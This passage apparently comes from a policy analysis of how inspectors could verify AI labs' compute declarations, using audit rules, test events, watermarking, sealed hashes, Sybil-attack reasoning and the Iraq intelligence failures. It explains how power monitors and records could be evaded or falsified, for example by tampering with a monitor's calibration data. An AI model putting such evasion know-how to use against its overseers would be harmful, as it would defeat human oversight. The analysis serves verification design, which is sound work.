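Inspectors can check a result like this by asking the engineer to change a dummy entry in each database while they watch. They then look for the change in the logs. If it was not logged, earlier changes may not have been logged either.

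The review covers only systems that inspectors can enter. An agreement might require the lab to open its login service but not require a utility or a foreign chip maker to open its systems. In the invented case, the inspectors have only written descriptions of access to C and E. The permission lists also come from a system that the lab's own administrators run, and they don't show stolen passwords, keys to the server room or an executive's authority over the administrators.

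This is probably the most sensitive of the five steps for the lab, because a complete list of accounts and who can reset them would be very useful to a hacker or a foreign intelligence service. Inspectors could read the list on one of the lab's computers and take away only the conclusion that A and D share an administrator.

### Step 3: ask the record keepers directly

Auditors have detailed rules for getting evidence from a client's bank or customers without letting the client interfere. The international standard is ISA 505, which Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, publishes as *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 505* (2018). The auditor decides what to ask and whom to ask, sends the request, and receives the answer directly. Under the American rule, *AS 2310* (2023), issued by the PCAOB, which oversees audits of listed companies, auditors must also guard against anyone intercepting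 or altering the exchange.

Several of these rules would carry over to an inspection.

| Rule for auditors | Source | What an inspector could do |
|---|---|---|
| Test addresses before sending anything | IAASA | Find the provider's contact details independently, not on an invoice that the lab supplied |
| Leave the figure blank for the other party to fill in | IAASA and PCAOB | Ask which accelerators the lab rented, not whether it is true that it rented none |
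| Consider whether the person replying is under pressure or biased | PCAOB | Ask the metering engineers, not the manager of the lab's account |
| Count a purely spoken answer as no reply | PCAOB | Get the answer in writing |
| Avoid any go-between whose safeguards the company could override | PCAOB | Refuse to exchange files through a portal that the lab or its vendor runs |

The blank form guards against a busy clerk signing a statement without checking it, but fewer people reply because filling it in takes more work. A weaker method, the negative request, asks the other party to write back only if it disagrees. The auditor then can't tell agreement from a letter that nobody opened. The FRC (2023), which sets auditing standards in Britain, prohibited negative requests in a revision that partly responded to its enforcement findings.

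Auditors can also look at the other party's data through a web portal. But the FRC's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023) warns that such access may show that the listed items are accurate without showing that the list is complete. A lab hiding a project would leave items out, so inspectors should ask for data on every machine in a building, including those that do not appear on the lab's bill.

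According to PCAOB, replies should raise suspicion if they come from an unexpected address, lack a signature, or don't include a copy of the original request. IAASA suggests telephoning the other party to check that it sent an email. The FRC draft says an unusually high number of replies can also be a sign of fraud.

Managers sometimes refuse to let the auditor write to an outsider, often citing a legal dispute. Under IAASA's rules, the auditor then has to test that reason, reconsider the risk of fraud and look for other evidence. An inspectorate could treat a lab's appeal to trade secrets the same way and report an unreasonable refusal to the parties to the agreement.

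In the invented case, the inspectors reach the metering team through the provider's head office and send a blank request about the building. The team replies that it keeps no separate count for dedicated clusters and that the billing office uses the lab's totals. This reply confirms what the contract suggested. The utility and the chip maker send files that match the copies the inspectors already had.

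A direct reply rules out a document that the lab forged or edited on the way, but it doesn't show that the person replying is honest, well informed or free to answer. Longtop's auditor wrote to the banks directly and still received false answers.

Writing to outsiders also reveals to them that an inspection is under way and perhaps which building interests the inspectors. Inspectors can hide which building it is by asking about all of the lab's buildings, but then they learn more about the lab's business than they need. Electricity readings are relatively easy to ask for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, describes electricity data as generally less sensitive than other intelligence sources and so easier to share with inspectors.

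### Step 4: cause an event and see which records notice

Inspectors can also trigger an event and compare how it appears in each record. They agree on a harmless workload with the lab in advance but choose the start time themselves, at short notice. Each source should register the event through its own path, with its own delay and errors.

Suppose 1,000 accelerators in a small building run a test program from 14:07 to 14:54, each drawing 1 kilowatt more than when idle. The scheduler should log 783 accelerator-hours, with start and stop times to the second. The utility's half-hourly readings should rise by about 383 kilowatt-hours for the period starting at 14:00 and 400 for the one starting at 14:30. The match should not be exact, because cooling systems react late and other machines in the building switch on and off. If it is exact, inspectors should suspect that somebody calculated the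 utility's file from the scheduler's log.

The inspectors in the invented case use two variations to test the link between A and B. They have the lab start the same program directly on the machines, bypassing the scheduler. They also have an administrator add an entry to the scheduler's database for a job that never ran.

| Event | Scheduler (A) | Invoice (B) | Electricity meter (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
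| A normal job | Registers it | Registers it | Registers it |
| The same job outside the scheduler | Nothing | Nothing | Registers it |
| An entry for a job that never ran | Registers it | Registers it | Nothing |

The invoice repeats the scheduler's errors, so it is a copy of the scheduler's record. The meter matches what physically happened. The two real runs cost about $3,000 in computing, at two dollars an accelerator-hour, and the inspectors learn little except how much power the machines draw. The invoice result takes longer because the provider bills monthly.

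These events could not have revealed the engineer who can edit both A and D, a link that appears only in the permission review.

The disputed building is harder to test because the lab claims that its racks are not yet in service. Data-centre builders often check new power systems with a load bank, essentially a large electric heater, so the inspectors have one brought in and switch it on at a time they choose. The utility's readings rise by the right amount. The inspectors also carry a visitor's badge through a door and have a technician replace a part in a working rack. D registers the badge within seconds, and the replacement appears in E two days later under the chip maker's case number.

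### Physical watermarking

Control engineers have a mathematical version of this test. *Secure control against replay attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2009) considers an attacker who records a plant's sensor readings during normal operation and plays them back while interfering with the plant. The paper compares this to burglars who replace a security camera's feed with an old recording.

Many control systems predict each sensor reading and raise an alarm if the predictions are too far off. For one sensor, the detection statistic is

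g = sum of (y − ŷ)² / σ²

where y is the reported reading, ŷ is the prediction, σ² is the normal variance of the gap between them, and the sum covers the last T readings. Without an attack, g averages T. With T = 20, it exceeds 37.6 only one time in a hundred, so an operator might set the alarm there.

This test can miss a replay. The system bases each prediction partly on the readings it receives, so its predictions gradually come to match the recording. In their survey *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, Liu, Mo and Johansson explain that if the mismatch between the two dies away, the alarm eventually goes off no more often during a replay than in normal operation. With one sensor, the mismatch is multiplied by a factor a from one reading to the next, so it dies away when a is between −1 and 1. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) shows that the same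 kind of detector can also fail in nonlinear systems.

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy was to add a small random signal, now called a physical watermark, to the commands that the controller sends. The controller knows the signal and includes it in its predictions. A live sensor responds to the new signal, while a recording contains only the response to an old one. If the watermark has variance q and a command moves the plant by b times its size, the average of g during a replay settles at

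T × (1 + 2U/σ²), where U = b²q / (1 − a²)

The factor of 2 arises because the prediction contains the new watermark's effect, the recording contains the old one's, and the two are unrelated. With a = 0.5, b = 1 and q = 0.6σ², U is 0.8σ², and the average of g over 20 readings rises from 20 to 52, well above the alarm level. The watermark also makes the plant run slightly worse. Doubling q doubles both this performance loss and the increase in g, so operators have to choose how much performance to give up.

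Later designs help separate faults from attacks. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) simulates a faulty sensor. The ordinary statistic raised an alarm, but a second statistic that tests for the watermark did not, because the watermark was still present. An inspector could use the same idea to tell a badly calibrated meter from a replayed file. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) describes a general procedure for tracing a private signal around a control loop to expose sensors that report falsified readings.

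In a lab, a test program takes the place of the command and the electricity reading takes the place of the sensor. Inspectors could toss a coin for each of 24 half-hours to decide whether the test program runs. An old recording of electricity readings would match the whole pattern by luck about once in 17 million tries.

The comparison does not extend to secrecy. Mo and Sinopoli's attacker does not know the watermark, but the lab sees the pattern because it has to run the test program. Anyone who knows the pattern and can edit a record can add the pattern to it. Liu and colleagues also report work showing that the early watermarking schemes fail against attackers who understand the physical system as well as its computers.

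### Passing the test and still missing the lie

A lab has no reason to hide an event that inspectors ordered, so a dishonest source can pass every test of this kind. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows how a monitor can fail without anyone noticing. Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia accelerator. Software learned the electrical pattern of declared work from recordings and raised an alarm at anything else. With complete recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of AI training hidden among declared work and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

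Kimpson then left some kinds of declared work out of the recordings that the software learned from. One of them, idle time, stayed in the recordings used to set the alarm level and pushed that level up. The monitor missed all 188 episodes, but it raised no false alarms, so it seemed to be working as well as before. Running some undisguised training exposed the fault, because the working monitor flagged all of it and the faulty one flagged 0.17 percent.

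Even that check can fail, because a dishonest operator might tamper with the samples that set the alarm level. Kimpson tested this by adding 18 five-second samples of training to the original 340. The monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of undisguised training, but it missed all of a run that shared the accelerator with declared work. He recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and use test events that closely resemble what a cheat would hide. The experiment used one chip and a small model, so its percentages may not hold in a data centre.

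Ordinary utility records are far less detailed than his sensor's readings. Kimpson and colleagues found in simulations that a meter has to take at least two readings a second to detect the regular pulse of a training run, but a utility may keep only one every half hour.

### Step 5: collect sealed records as they are made

For future months, inspectors can have each source deposit its records as it makes them. A deposit could be a full copy, encrypted or physically sealed, that inspectors may open only under agreed conditions. It could also be a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file.

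Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases an inspection system on such fingerprints. Devices tap the network traffic between a data centre's machines. The lab keeps the traffic, and the inspecting side receives only signed fingerprints of it. Inspectors later pick fingerprints at random, and the lab has to supply the matching data to a secure computer on site, which reports only what both sides have agreed to release. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies work together to cheat.

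The same arrangement could cover scheduler exports, meter readings and badge logs, as long as each record keeper sends its fingerprints directly to the inspectorate. Regular, numbered deposits would make a missing one obvious. If somebody altered 1 percent of the records after the fingerprints were deposited, 300 random checks would miss every change about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

A fingerprint alone reveals little of the lab's confidential information. But if an hourly entry can take only a few thousand values, anyone holding its fingerprint can try them all until one matches. The record keeper prevents this by adding a long random string to each entry before calculating the fingerprint. Full copies are riskier for the lab, but inspectors would still have the records if the lab deleted the originals. With fingerprints, the agreement would have to treat a missing original as a failed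 check.

Depositing a record's fingerprint protects the record only against later changes. If the lab leaves the forbidden job out of its log at 3 a.m. and deposits the log's fingerprint at 4 a.m., the log will always match its fingerprint despite the omission. Cankaya's system has a similar gap, because the fingerprints do not show what kind of data they came from. The draft, also posted online as *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, lets the lab supply labels but treats them only as the lab's claims.

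Deposits make a forger's work harder. The forger must have each false record ready by its deposit deadline, before knowing which building the inspectors will ask about. A ministry that decided to help only after hearing of an inspection would be too late. In the invented case nobody had made deposits, so the records for the disputed month lack this protection.

Mismatches will also happen by accident. Cankaya's example is a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, and he warns that a cheater could pass off a real violation as an accident of this kind. He suggests testing the system beforehand to learn which errors are common, and agreeing on how to investigate the rest.

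### Why a clean result cannot prove separateness

In the invented case, C and E pass every test. The utility's meter registers the load bank correctly, its staff answer promptly, and nobody at the lab can log in to its systems. Yet its readings for the disputed month were false because they did not reflect the roughly 2 gigawatt-hours that the hidden accelerators had used. A ministry could have ordered one engineer to lower the readings and then left the meter alone. None of the steps would reveal this to the inspectors.

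Peer-to-peer networks, where many computers cooperate without anyone in charge, face a related problem. They protect themselves by giving the same task to several machines, which fails if one participant secretly runs them all. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can always pose as several, except under the unrealistic assumptions that everyone has nearly equal resources and that identity tests are closely coordinated.

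A remote computer can prove that it is a separate machine only by doing something, such as solving a puzzle. A participant with ten times the usual resources can solve ten puzzles at once and pass as ten computers. If the puzzles arrive one after another, an ordinary machine can do the same. Inspectors should therefore question the provider, the utility and the chip maker at the same time, with a short deadline, so that nobody can pass the answers along. A ministry with staff in several offices could still answer for all three.

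According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, a trusted authority that certifies identities is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. But Douceur offered no way to make sure that each participant gets only one identity, and in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person. By visiting the utility and the provider, inspectors can establish that both are real companies with their own staff, but they cannot rule out that a third party gives orders to both. The host state normally vouches for companies, but it may be the party the inspectors suspect.

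Latent control makes the problem worse. A permission review will still list an unused password, but there is no record of a secret order that a ministry has not yet given. Inspectors also have no figures on how often these steps find real links. Fides had billions of certificates to compare but found only about a third of the links in its test cases.

Suppose inspectors start with a 5 percent suspicion of common control, made up of 2 percent for copying, 2 percent for shared administrators and 1 percent for a secret state order. Suppose their tests would find 95 percent of copying, 70 percent of shared administrators and no secret orders. If the tests find nothing, the suspicion falls to about 1.8 percent, and more than half of that is for a secret order. Even perfect tests for copying and shared administrators would leave it at about 1 percent.

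## How much weight agreement deserves when some sources are linked

Even good tests leave some suspicion of a hidden link, and inspectors still have to decide whether to accept the lab's declaration. They will judge the evidence better if they count how many parties could have falsified the records rather than how many records there are.

### Counting linked sets

The rule is to group linked record sources together, count each group once, and find the smallest number of parties that could together falsify all the records. This requires a list of what each party can alter. In the invented case of five sources and one false declaration, the dependency map and the permission review supply most of that list.

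| Party | Records it can falsify |
|---|---|
| The lab | A (scheduler), B (cloud invoice), D (badges and rotas) |
| The cloud provider | B |
| The electricity utility | C (meter readings) |
| The host state, if it uses its powers | A, B, C, D |
| The chip maker | E (support data) |

If the host state stays out, falsifying everything takes three parties: the lab, the utility and the chip maker. The cloud provider need not take part, because it bills from the lab's own totals. If the host state joins in, the state and the chip maker are enough.

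Linked sets of records sometimes overlap. Suppose one contractor can edit records 1 and 2, and another can edit records 2 and 3. The three records should count as two sources, because the two contractors would have to cooperate to falsify all of them. Counting each record separately would give three sources, and merging all linked records would give one.

Inspectors should group sources only when they have found a link between them or have good reason to assume one. If they merely suspect a link, they should account for it in the formula through c, the chance that one party controls everything.

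### The final calculation

Suppose again that each separate set fails to expose a lie one time in ten, and that inspectors start out 80 percent sure the declaration is true.

| What the inspectors assume | Sets | Likelihood ratio if all agree | Chance that the declaration is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five sources are separate | 5 | 100,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| The lab controls A, B and D | 3 | 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
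| The host state controls A, B, C and D | 2 | 100 | 1 in 400 |
| The same, with a 5% chance that E shares the controller | 2 | About 17 | 1 in 68 |

The 5 percent in the last row might reflect an alliance between the host state and the chip maker's government, or a chip maker that depends on the lab's business. The inspectors would then be 98.5 percent sure of the declaration. If they need to be 99 percent sure, which takes a ratio of about 25, they should not accept it until they have brought the 5 percent down to about 3 percent.

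One in ten is also too generous for this case. The lab wrote the declaration and controls A, B and D, so a planned lie would nearly always match them. If the host state helped, C would match as well. E supports the declaration only by having no entries, which the lab could have arranged. If a lie would match the domestic records nine times in ten and E half the time, the ratio drops to about 2. Five matching records from four organisations would then raise the inspectors' confidence only from 80 percent to about 89 percent.

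Inspectors should then record the declaration as unresolved, which is different from accusing the lab. Baker and colleagues suggest that they escalate their response to ambiguous findings, first asking for clarification, then investigating the doubtful facility more closely, then demanding more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases demanding that the lab switch machines off during the investigation.

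Inspectors would first ask the lab why 2,000 expensive accelerators stood idle for a month. If they investigated further, they could start with the servers' solid-state drives, which keep a running total of the data written to them. A month of research would normally leave a much higher total than an idle month. The lab could replace the drives or perhaps reset the totals, but it would have to think of doing so before the inspectors thought to check.

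Inspectors could also look for a source that neither the host state nor the chip maker can influence. If a lie would get past it one time in ten, adding it would raise the ratio from 17 to about 170, or from 2 to about 21. A ratio of 21 is still not quite enough for inspectors who want to be 99 percent sure.

Governments, not statisticians, will decide how much certainty is enough. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than findings from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

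Daley fears that demands for certainty could keep escalating. A state that worries about spying restricts access, which leaves doubts about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand a stricter standard, which requires more access to meet. He wants governments to state the remaining uncertainty openly and to base new demands for access on tested evidence. Parties could go further and agree on a required ratio before the first inspection, making it harder for either side to change the standard after seeing the result.

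In Daley's example of a US–China agreement, labs, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters would all keep tamper-evident records under national law. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and other monitoring. The inventories and monitoring matter so much because, under the counting rule, the national records would be a single linked set if one government could order changes to all of them, however many companies kept them.

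### Sources the host state cannot reach

Several kinds of evidence could come from outside the host state's control, but other parties may control them.

| Source | What it could show in the invented case | Who might control it |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign supplier's records | Activations, repairs and spare parts | The supplier's home state; the lab, by cutting off contact |
| The inspectors' own power meter | Electricity use after installation | The meter's maker; anyone who tampers with it or bypasses it |
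| A thermal satellite image | Heat leaving the building | The satellite operator's home state |
| A whistleblower | What the machines were doing | An employer or state that threatens the person; a rival state that pays for accusations |

The chip maker counts as an outside source only when it is abroad. An American lab that uses Nvidia's chips answers to the same government as Nvidia, and a Chinese lab that uses Huawei's chips answers to the same government as Huawei. In the invented case, if the chip maker were in the host state, all five records would be within that state's reach.

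When the chip maker is foreign, its government might help the host state hide a project if the two are allies, but would be more likely to expose it if they are rivals. A rival's record that supports the declaration is therefore strong evidence, provided the lab could not have kept the information from reaching the rival. If the rival's record contradicts the declaration, inspectors have to consider that the rival may have invented the contradiction.

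Suppliers of cooling equipment or transformers may be in third countries with less at stake. Baker and colleagues count supplier information among 15 supplementary methods that are too narrow or too easy to evade to rely on alone. But evading one method can expose a violator to another. A state that built a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that have done such work, and somebody there could report it.

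Inspectors have the most control over their own meter. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole data centre, although inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. They could buy the meters from suppliers they trust, seal them in tamper-evident cases, and check a random sample. Because the lab will worry about hidden spying equipment, it could take some of the meters apart, and inspectors could be limited to reading the logs on site and under supervision. The meters would help verify future declarations, but not the one for the disputed month.

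A satellite might provide independent evidence. The 2,000 hidden accelerators drew 1.4 kilowatts each, or 2.8 megawatts in total, and nearly all of that left the building as heat. An archive could still hold a commercial thermal image from a clear night that month. The image could not distinguish research from customer service, but the lab declared the racks idle, so heat alone would contradict the declaration. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as supplementary because a violator can build underground. That matters less for a building the lab has already declared, although the lab might pipe the heat elsewhere.

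Suppose the image shows a warm roof, which is 50 times as likely if the machines were running as if they were idle. The inspectors who were 98.5 percent sure that the machines were idle would now be about 57 percent sure. The less trusting inspectors, who gave the five records a ratio of 2, would fall from 89 percent to about 14 percent, so one contradiction from outside can outweigh several agreeing records that share a controller.

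Satellite companies also answer to governments. In March 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through an American government programme. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) studies 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and describes satellites and signals intelligence as sovereign capabilities. All ten clauses in its data that forbid interference with such monitoring are in treaties between two parties. The paper argues that an AI treaty with many members should protect such monitoring too.

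Whistleblowers can explain what the machines were for, which the meter and the image cannot show. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, but a secret project could have far fewer possible informants, and automation will reduce the number further. They suggest developers could train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. They concede people could remove that behaviour, though those people would then know about the violation and might report it themselves.

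Outside sources can be linked to one another. If a lab in the Gulf uses American chips, the chip maker, the satellite company and the intelligence service offering tips may all be American. The host state could not falsify their evidence, but the US government might be able to influence all three, so inspectors should hesitate to count them as three independent sources.

### Testing the six layers

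The same counting rule applies to Baker and colleagues' claim that their six layers of verification are "largely independent". Six layers make 15 pairs, and for each pair one can name a party that might weaken both.

| Pair of layers | Possible common controller |
|---|---|
| Chip security features and network taps | A chip maker that also makes the networking hardware the taps must read |
| Chip security features and analog sensors | The chip maker, if inspectors need its performance figures to interpret power readings |
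| Network taps and analog sensors | Whoever runs the computers that analyse both sets of data |
| Chip security features with whistleblowers or interviews (2 pairs) | The host state, if the chip maker is also based there |
| Taps or sensors with whistleblowers or interviews (4 pairs) | The host state, which can get into the building and threaten the staff |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | The host state, which can intimidate both groups |
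| National intelligence with whistleblowers or interviews (2 pairs) | The host state's security service, which watches the staff and hunts for foreign agents |
| National intelligence with chip features, taps or sensors (3 pairs) | The state that runs the intelligence service, if it also supplies the hardware |

Baker and colleagues anticipated many of these links. They designed the system for a case in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all collude under government direction. Their safeguards are meant to keep any one side from controlling a layer.

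All parties would use the same simple, published designs for the taps and sensors. Each side could scan the devices, dismantle a sample and watch the manufacturing. For chips, inspectors could remove a sample's layers one by one, photograph them under a microscope and compare them with the declared design. They could also run the same calculation on devices from different suppliers, which would expose a hidden function unless the suppliers had coordinated. At a shared analysis centre, the inspectors would operate the equipment and the inspected state would control what information left the building.

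The safeguards for people are less technical. A state can put its citizens under video surveillance or tamper with their computers, so secure internet tools may not protect a whistleblower. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the inspected side regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors have secured. All visits would last the same amount of time, so a long conversation would not give anyone away. There, an employee could check the company's declarations on a computer whose screen neither side's representatives could see. Whistleblowers might also receive money or asylum.

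Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem too. *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's March 2003 update to the UN Security Council, described how Iraqi scientists had at first insisted on recording their interviews and keeping the tapes. The agency had recently held two private interviews without recordings, and thought that interviews outside Iraq might be the best way to ensure people spoke freely. But even someone interviewed abroad may still be open to pressure if they have family at home.

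Baker and colleagues also argue that the layers protect one another. A state that wanted to sabotage a chip's security features would need engineers to do it, and any of them might talk. This is an advantage only if staff are free to talk, so a state that can intimidate them also weakens the technical layers.

The chip layer also depends on inspectors first finding the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters. Until they do, chips that refuse to run forbidden work are no use against a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues expect that search to require satellite images and non-technical methods, and they call this part of the chip layer only partly redundant with the others.

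If the safeguards work, a cautious inspector might still count the six layers as four: the chip features, the taps and sensors together, the whistleblowers and interviews together, and foreign intelligence. With the usual one-in-ten assumption, full agreement would have a ratio of 10,000, compared with a million for six separate layers. If the host state can tamper with the devices, intimidate the staff and give orders to the chip maker, only foreign intelligence is outside its control. The number of separate layers against deliberate deception therefore depends on who makes the equipment and whether the staff can speak safely.

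### How the IAEA combines its evidence

The IAEA, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has decades of experience with this problem. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 IAEA tools and describes three streams of information that the agency compares when it evaluates a state, roughly once a year.

The first stream comes from the state and includes itemised lists of the nuclear material at each facility, with its type, quantity and location. The second comes from the agency's own work, mainly inspections, and can contradict those lists. The third combines open sources, the agency's databases and information that states volunteer about one another. Software gathers open material such as news reports, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check each item and correct its labels.

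Krawec credits the system's accuracy to this overlap. Under the counting rule, a more specific reason may be that the first two streams have different controllers. A state can falsify its own lists but would have to deceive the agency's inspectors separately. An AI inspectorate that relied on invoices, job logs and utility readings would mostly have the first stream, even if private companies kept the records.

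Items in the third stream need to be sorted by original source before anyone counts them as separate evidence. Ten newspaper articles based on one government press release should be grouped with the state's own declaration. Tips from ten governments may all come from one defector.

Krawec thinks researchers could soon build an open-source database for AI, because it would need nobody's permission. She considers mandatory hardware lists much less feasible, since they would require a central body with the power to demand them. An early AI inspectorate might therefore have plenty of open-source material but too little evidence of its own to check that material against.

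### When the accusers share a source

Hidden links between sources can also make a false accusation look well supported. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, so an AI inspectorate would probably depend on them too. The intelligence failures before the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how reports from a single source can look like independent confirmation.

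In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate concluded with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq, part of a 2005 report to the US president, traced this conclusion mainly to an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Germany's intelligence service controlled access to him and passed his statements to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency issued almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

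The estimate attributed the mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". Besides Curveball there were three, and each had supplied a single report.

| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | What the WMD Commission found |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA withdrew his reports as fabricated in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | He took back his claim in October 2003 |
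| A source linked to an Iraqi exile group | 1 | The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a warning in May 2002 that he was a fabricator |
| A fourth source | 1 | A foreign service refused to reveal who he was |

Analysts started using the third man's report again two months after the warning because nobody had withdrawn the report. The claim had more than 100 reports behind it in the files, but it rested mostly on one person, whom American intelligence could not question until 2004.

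Some of the evidence cited to support Curveball's account did not test whether Iraq had the laboratories he described. A CIA memo from December 2002 gave as one reason for trusting him that American contractors had reproduced his design and found that it worked. This showed only that such a laboratory was possible. Images also confirmed the locations of some buildings he had described, but a CIA officer objected that this proved only that he had been there. When other images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used, analysts suggested that Iraq might have put it up to deceive satellites.

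After the invasion, troops found two trailers, and Curveball said some of their parts resembled those he had described. The CIA cited the trailers as evidence of a weapons programme. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

In late 2001 and early 2002, one foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a planned sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. One report contained what it called the verbatim text of an agreement for 500 tons. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome forged documents about the same deal. The CIA later concluded that the reports were based on the forged documents. Before then, an official who saw both might have thought that the documents confirmed the reports.

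Other details made the story more believable. Earlier reporting showed that an Iraqi ambassador had been planning a trip to Niger in 1999, and Iraq later told the IAEA that one of its officials had made such a visit. But a forger can include true events, so a match on the trip was weak evidence about the uranium.

According to the CIA's *Iraq’s Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), the United States expressed doubts about the documents when it gave them to the IAEA in February 2003. The IAEA said its investigation centred on documents from "a number of States". It compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded that they were not authentic. The WMD Commission listed faults including forged signatures, misspelled words and a reference to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew its three reports in April 2003. However, a British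 inquiry led by Lord Butler concluded in 2004 that Britain's claim about African uranium rested on other intelligence and was well founded.

Many American analysts made the opposite mistake about the aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and the analysts treated that explanation as a cover story for a nuclear programme. The IAEA examined Iraqi design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, interviewed staff, and concluded that the tubes were probably not for enriching uranium. Investigators reached the same conclusion after the war. Much of the IAEA's evidence had come from the state under suspicion, but it was true. When inspectors discount records that one party could have falsified, they should give them little or no weight rather than treat them as signs of guilt.

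The arithmetic for accusations is the same as for declarations. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20 percent chance that a lab has a hidden project, and then five intelligence services report one. If each report is ten times as likely when the project exists as when it doesn't, five independent reports raise the odds to 25,000 to 1. If all five came from one defector, the odds are 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71 percent. A probability of 71 percent would justify an inspection but not a finding of violation.

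The WMD Commission found that CIA analysts often could not tell from a series of reports whether several people had supplied the information or one person had repeated it. It also warned that allied services could unknowingly pass the same source's claims back and forth. An inspectorate could ask each state to attach an anonymous code to every source and to say whether it had questioned the person itself or received the information from another service. If a source turned out to be a fabricator, the inspectorate could withdraw every report with that code. Two services might still question the same person and give him different codes, so reports whose origin the states refuse to explain should count as one source.

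Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states tend not to demand a special inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically. An agreement could add a second trigger for declarations whose supporting records all turn out to belong to one or two linked sets. Inspections could then begin without a government having to make an accusation.
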